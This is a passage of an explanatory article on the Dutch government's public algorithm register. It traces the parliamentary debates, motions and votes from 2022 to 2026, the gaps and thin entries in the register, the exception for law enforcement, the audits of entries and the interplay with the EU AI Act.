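The website algoritmes.overheid.nl went live on 21 December with 109 algorithms, according to Gemeente.nu. They came from twelve organisations, including municipalities, provinces and agencies, according to *Beyond transparency*, an early 2023 article in the professional magazine Compact. This was a small group in a country that then had more than 340 municipalities. The Interior Ministry (Ministerie van BZK) later told the House that some of its own algorithms were there from the start.

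Van Huffelen called the register a first version and said what was missing. The ministry had entered the data by hand, in consultation with the organisations, and still had to build the link that would fetch descriptions automatically from their own registers. The metadata standard was also provisional, and she promised to evaluate it in 2023.

The government had not yet defined "algorithm" or decided which algorithms belonged in the register. Without a definition, it could not make registration mandatory or measure how complete the register was. The officials' note shows that other ministries had asked Van Huffelen to stress that these decisions would come in 2023. Those ministries would have to fill the register themselves, so they had an interest in keeping its scope open.

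Van Huffelen expected a registration duty to take effect in 2024 at the earliest, after a test of whether public bodies could carry it out. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act, which would require a public European database of high-risk AI systems, and she wanted to see the final text before deciding whether Dutch public bodies needed extra rules. Waiting avoided making organisations register the same system twice under different definitions, but it also postponed the duty that the House had voted for in 2021.

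The source code the ministry published at the launch was for the register's own website. Anyone could inspect it and suggest improvements.

### Dekker-Abdulaziz and the high-risk algorithms

According to Compact, Van Huffelen promised the House in February 2023 that information on all government algorithms would be public by the end of that year. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66, a governing party, was dissatisfied with the pace. On 13 June she noted in a motion (*Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, 2023) that public bodies still made little use of either the register or the IAMA.

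She asked that from then on every new high-risk algorithm in central government go into the register and undergo an IAMA. Each ministry would also have to report to the House every year on its progress in registering existing and new algorithms.

Her motion was narrower than Dassen's. He had wanted a duty for all public bodies, whereas hers left out municipalities and provinces, and its immediate duty covered only new high-risk algorithms. This made it easier to carry out, because ministers can instruct their own departments without waiting for a new law. But ministries had no immediate duty to register a fraud model that had been running for ten years, which was covered only by the annual report.

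The House adopted the motion on 20 June, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Jaarverslagen en slotwetten BZK, EZK en JenV 2022 inzake digitalisering* (2023). This time the VVD and the Christian Democrats voted in favour, and the PVV voted against, along with FvD, JA21 and the Van Haga group. The two governing parties had accepted a register in January 2021 and rejected a general duty that November before accepting this limited one. They may have objected more to the breadth of Dassen's motion than to compulsion itself, but the voting record doesn't include their reasons.

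### What an entry contains

The organisation that uses an algorithm is responsible for its entry, so a municipality describes its own algorithms and checks the quality of the descriptions. If it has no register of its own, it can enter the information directly in the central one. Compact expected each entry to take several days, because someone has to collect information from different experts and agree the text with everyone involved.

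The fields in the first version included the algorithm's purpose, its impact, whether the organisation had carried out a risk analysis before using it, and whether the algorithm's benefit justifies its effect on people (proportionality). In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), the government acknowledged that some entries still had empty fields and said that several organisations, including the municipality of Utrecht, were going to improve theirs.

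Later guidance for the register sorts algorithms into categories. In the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2025), the social affairs minister used two of them to plan the ministry's registrations. Category A covers high-risk AI systems, on which the EU AI Act places strict duties. Category B covers impactful algorithms, which matter to citizens but are not high-risk AI systems.

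SyRI shows why the register needs category B. Even if SyRI was only the simple decision tree that the State described, it could determine whose file an inspector opened. A decision tree may not count as AI under the Act if officials write all its rules by hand, in which case a register limited to category A would omit it.

An early 2023 entry for an algorithm that recognises licence plates gives an idea of what a citizen could learn from the register. The organisation's full answer under "proportionality", as Compact quotes it in English, was "No, this is an addition to manual enforcement."

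A driver who reads this learns that a public body uses software to read licence plates for enforcement, and that officials still carry out checks by hand. Before the register, she might not have known to ask about the software.

She cannot tell from the answer why the organisation thinks the software is justified. To judge whether it is, she would need to know what problem the manual checks left unsolved and how many plates the software reads to find one offender. She would also want to know how often it misreads a plate and what happens to the data of drivers who did nothing wrong. She cannot work out any of this from the fact that the software supplements manual work. Software can be far more intrusive than the manual checks it supplements, since a camera can read many more plates in an hour than an inspector can.

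A better answer in that field would not explain an individual fine either. Compact distinguishes general transparency about an algorithm from an explanation of one person's case and argues, much as Dekker had in 2018, that the explanation is more valuable to the person affected. If the driver suspects that the software confused an 8 with a B, she needs the photograph and the name of whoever checked it, and she has to get them from the organisation that fined her.

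## Why the register was called voluntary and incomplete

From the register's first weeks, members of parliament complained that most government algorithms were missing from it and that no law required public bodies to add them. They also objected to the exception for law enforcement and to entries that contained very little information.

### Missing entries

On 15 February 2023, eight weeks after the launch, Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks told a House committee that central government had registered fewer than 30 algorithms. The Court of Audit knew of at least 86. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), she added that even fraud-detection algorithms were missing, and she asked the government to register the algorithms with the greatest impact first.

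Six weeks later, Stephan van Baarle (DENK) and Barbara Kathmann (Labour) made the same comparison in *Motie van de leden Van Baarle en Kathmann* (2023), with 28 registered algorithms against the 86 that ministries had reported to the Court. The VVD member Rahimi, who counted 109 entries on the website, was puzzled and asked whether there was a second register (Tweede Kamer, *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*). Van Baarle answered that he thought his number came from the Court's inventory.

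As Bouchallikh worded it, her figure covered only central government, while the 109 also included municipalities and provinces, which probably explains the difference. The motion's comparison is therefore fair for the ministries, though its text wrongly gives 28 as the total for the whole register. The comparison is also rough, because ministries may have had more algorithms than the 86 they reported, and the 28 were not necessarily among those 86.

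Van Huffelen did not dispute that the register was far from complete. She said her ministry was pressing central and local government to fill it.

Open State (2024), a foundation that campaigns for open government, later estimated a larger gap. In December 2024 it estimated that, after two years, the register contained 2% of impactful government algorithms, and it called the promise of a complete register in 2025 unattainable. It also found that public bodies looked to one another for leadership and saw openness about algorithms as a risk.

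In the months that followed, members cited different figures for the share of algorithms in the register. In a committee debate in January 2025, DENK's Ergin recalled that only 5% of systems had been found in the register the year before (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2025). Koekkoek of Volt said that 600 algorithms were registered, which she called 2% of those with a direct impact on citizens, and that the government had an estimated 16,000 algorithms in total. Three weeks later, Ergin put the registered share at 4%.

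Six hundred out of 16,000 is nearly 4%, so Koekkoek's 2% must be based on a different count. Nobody could determine the true share, because the government had no complete list of its algorithms. But every estimate put the registered share far below 10%.

### No duty to register

In a debate on 25 January 2023, GroenLinks asked for compulsory participation in the register, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Green Left wants mandatory participation in algorithm registry for governments* (2023). Van Huffelen liked the idea but still maintained that participation could not become compulsory before 2024.

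In motion 992, Van Baarle and Kathmann asked the government to require public bodies to register all high-risk algorithms before the end of 2023, regardless of what happened to the EU AI Act. In motion 989, they asked it to define "high-risk algorithm" and draw up a full list.

Van Huffelen advised against both. She said the government still had to decide what belonged in the register, and she preferred to rely on voluntary cooperation until then. She also did not want a separate Dutch definition, because many algorithms that Dutch organisations use come from abroad and the European definition would apply everywhere.

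Van Baarle asked how Van Huffelen could prefer a definition that the EU had not finished. From what he had read, it would be based on a list of sectors, and he doubted that this would catch all discriminatory systems. He said he was fed up with being sent from one document to the next. When he asked for safeguards in contracts for outsourced algorithms, Van Huffelen pointed to the government's implementation framework, a guide to the responsible use of algorithms. When he asked for binding safeguards in that framework, she pointed to the AI Act.

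She had a practical point, since a supplier might otherwise face different demands in each country. But this justified waiting only in the case of systems that the Act would cover. The Ministerie van Financiën later reported that the tax authority, whose risk model had started the discussion, had no algorithms in category A (high-risk AI systems) and 84 in category B (impactful algorithms). If the ministry classified them correctly, a duty limited to the Act's high-risk systems would not require the tax authority to register any of them.

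The House rejected both motions on 4 April 2023, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*. The four governing parties (VVD, D66, the Christian Democrats and the ChristenUnie) voted against, as did the PVV, whose votes had carried Dassen's motion for a general duty in 2021. Dassen's motion still stood, and in January 2025 Koekkoek complained that successive cabinets had responded to it for more than three years by saying they would wait for the AI Act.

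### The exception for law enforcement

Bouchallikh had objected in January 2023 to the exception for algorithms used in law enforcement, which she saw as curtailing civil rights. Van Huffelen replied that publishing these algorithms would invite abuse, and that the data protection authority could see how they worked.

In March, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party asked the government to drop the exception altogether. Van Huffelen advised against her motion, number 987, with much the same argument about gaming the system that Dekker had used in 2018. She conceded that organisations could publish something about these algorithms, but not every detail. Van Baarle asked how they would decide which details to publish, since the choice would be arbitrary without a guideline. Van Huffelen promised to write something about this in the implementation framework.

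Leijten then rewrote her motion, which became number 1001. The new text would remove the blanket exception. A public body could still keep an algorithm secret if publication would harm criminal investigations, but it would have to give reasons and let the supervisor see how the algorithm worked. The House adopted the rewritten motion on 4 April. D66 and the ChristenUnie broke with their coalition partners to support it, and the PVV and FvD also voted in favour.

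The rewritten motion is close to motion 117, which Buitenweg co-signed in 2018. The older motion would also have required the government to publish the result of its audit of any secret algorithm.

On the same day, the House adopted a motion by Kathmann, Van Baarle and Bouchallikh to study whether teams of experts with full, confidential access to an algorithm could help fight discrimination. Even the VVD and the Christian Democrats voted for it. Five years earlier, Buitenweg had pressed the VVD's Middendorp to accept testing by a closed committee.

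An exception can hide an algorithm such as the Public Prosecution Service's Preselect Recidive, which estimates how likely a young person is to reoffend after contact with the police. In the January 2025 debate, Six Dijkstra of the centrist party Nieuw Sociaal Contract called it very prone to error. He said it could make the difference between a referral to Halt, which deals with minor youth offences outside the courts, and a prosecution that might end in a criminal record. The young people concerned were not told that the algorithm existed.

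The gaming argument is weak in a case like this. A sixteen-year-old who learns that an earlier arrest raises the score can't undo the arrest, but a lawyer could use the information to challenge the score.

After Leijten's motion, the Ministerie van Financiën still listed a category D in its 2025 letter on registration, for algorithms to which grounds for exception apply. This category is compatible with the motion as long as organisations give their reasons case by case, but a citizen would not be able to tell from the label alone whether they had.

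### Entries that explain little

Slootweg, a Christian Democrat, looked through the register before the February 2023 debate. He found that many entries lacked a clear description of how the algorithm worked, and argued that there could be no transparency without one. In the same debate, Bouchallikh said that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights doubted whether citizens could use the information and warned that registration was no substitute for continuous checks on the systems.

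The Court of Audit's work supports the second concern. It had examined nine government algorithms in depth, and Computable reports that only three met all its requirements. The problems with the other six ranged from poor control over performance to bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. An organisation that does not know its algorithm is biased cannot report the bias in its own register entry.

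Van Huffelen answered that entries would state whether an organisation had carried out human rights and data protection assessments. Readers could then at least ask for the documents. But Bouchallikh said in February 2023 that no organisation had yet completed a human rights assessment.

A proper check of the entries came more than three years later. The Interior Ministry commissioned it from the Auditdienst Rijk, central government's own audit service, which examined 37 entries from ten central government organisations. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises the results, which the government published on 23 October 2026:

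- Organisations nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly, but most of the substantive fields departed from the register's publication standard.
- Under "considerations", where an organisation should weigh the pros and cons of its algorithm, it almost always gave only the advantages.
- The field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries.
- An outsider could not follow a third of them.

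Thirty-seven entries are a small sample, and none came from a municipality. The auditors also work for the government, although that makes such a critical result more credible. An empty assessment field may mean that nobody did an assessment, or that somebody did one and forgot to mention it. Either way, a citizen can't tell from the field whether an assessment was done, which is what it was supposed to show.

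The auditors also found that one reason entries were missing altogether was that five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought from a supplier. Two of the five called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user had to register an algorithm. Van Baarle had already said in 2023 that the government had no overview of the algorithms it outsourced. The House voted down his proposal for model contracts, which would have dealt with discrimination in outsourced algorithms but not with their registration.

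### Plans from every ministry

Van Huffelen had promised information on all government algorithms by the end of 2023, but by early 2025 the ministries had agreed to a narrower target of registering at least their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. On 20 February Six Dijkstra asked each ministry to send the House a plan for its impactful algorithms as well before the summer, and asked for a progress letter at the end of the year (the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*). His request included the algorithms that select people for checks, most of which would never fall under the high-risk target.

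Zsolt Szabó, by then the junior minister for digitalisation, left the decision to the House. The House adopted the motion on 4 March with only the Christian Democrats voting against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025). The House rejected a motion by Ergin for a separate list of algorithms that affect people without meaningful human intervention. Szabó had said that filling the register would meet that request. Ergin replied that a simple list would be quicker, because a register entry requires much more information.

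The plans showed that the work was uneven. The Interior Ministry, which runs the register, counted 21 entries from its own organisations. Fourteen came from the national office for identity data and only one from the core department. The tax authority had dealt with 39 of its 84 impactful algorithms.

The climate ministry (Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei) had no entries in the register. In a letter of 18 June 2025, *Planning en voortgang Algoritmeregister impactvolle algoritmen KGG*, the minister explained that few staff had the necessary IT knowledge and that they also had to modernise old systems. Algorithms also change, so a single inventory is never enough.

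That zero may not be as bad as it looks. According to the letter, the core department and the emissions authority had no algorithms that belonged in the register. The mining regulator expected to register one by October, although that algorithm was neither high-risk nor impactful. But the core department planned to repeat its inventory in November and deliver an overview by mid-2026. A visitor to the website cannot tell whether a ministry with no entries has no algorithms to register or has not finished looking for them.

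In May 2025 Michiel van Nispen, who had worked with Buitenweg on the partnerships bill, asked the government to register every algorithm that might use risk profiling or select people automatically. These were the algorithms that mattered most after the benefits scandal. In *Motie van het lid Van Nispen* (2025), he noted that the government had not carried out an earlier request to publish its selection algorithms. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but he argued that without documentation nobody can establish whether an official contributed meaningfully to a decision or merely approved the computer's choice. It is unclear how the House voted on the motion.

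### The 2025 letter and the position in late 2026

On 9 September 2025, Szabó's successor, Eddie van Marum, the State Secretary for the Interior and Kingdom Relations, answered the House's question about whether the law should make registration compulsory. He reported that the register had grown from 675 algorithms on 1 January to 1,000, and concluded that a legal duty was "not (yet)" opportune.

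Van Marum argued against a duty for now because he expected other measures to make it unnecessary. He wrote that public bodies had become more aware of the risks and that the AI Act had clarified which applications needed extra transparency. He wanted to turn the Algorithm Framework, the successor to Van Huffelen's implementation framework, into a set of norms that an independent IT auditor could test. The governing board of a public body would then account for the auditor's statement to its elected council or a similar body, which would also support the national supervisors. He had also asked the Auditdienst Rijk to test the register's quality and completeness.

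The plan had merit because an audit can find problems that a register entry would not mention, but it depended on organisations knowing and using the framework. A year later, the measures Van Marum had preferred to a duty had mostly not been put into practice. A second study by the same audit service, published in October 2026, covered eight central government organisations and found that six had barely known the framework beforehand. Staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex. Only three of the eight organisations could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with the GDPR. Gemeente.nu also reports that the framework concentrates on AI and pays less attention to other algorithms, such as automated risk selection.

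The register grew by 325 entries in just over eight months, or about 40 a month. At that rate, it would need more than thirty years to reach Koekkoek's 16,000. Not all of those algorithms belong in the register, since many are trivial, but the pace does not suggest that voluntary registration was close to complete. When the register reached 1,000 entries, NL Digital Government announced that the responsible team would continue to urge public bodies to register their algorithms.

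That is still the latest known total, and no general legal duty to register algorithms is known to have followed. It is unclear whether the ministries met their end-of-2025 deadline for high-risk systems. An organisation without a procedure for the algorithms it buys can hardly be sure it has registered them all. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called on the new cabinet to invest in the register and the framework.

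Article 49 of the AI Act will require public bodies to register their use of most high-risk AI systems in a European database. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public. In February 2025 Szabó expected the rules for high-risk systems to take effect in 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone most of them until December 2027. The wait has been much longer than Van Huffelen foresaw, and registration of category B will remain voluntary under the Act.

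Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that now pays the childcare allowance, planned to register its algorithms in 2026. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency report based on the newspaper de Volkskrant, reported on 5 December that year that one of them was still missing from the register. The agency has used this algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a large amount, so that it can offer them a personal adviser before they get into debt. More than 1,800 parents had accepted the offer by June 2024, and the algorithm had identified most of them.

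Its purpose is the opposite of the old risk model's. But in May 2025 the Court of Audit warned that the agency could use what parents told their advisers for supervision or fraud control, because colleagues who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. A parent who receives such an offer cannot use the register to find out how the agency selected her.
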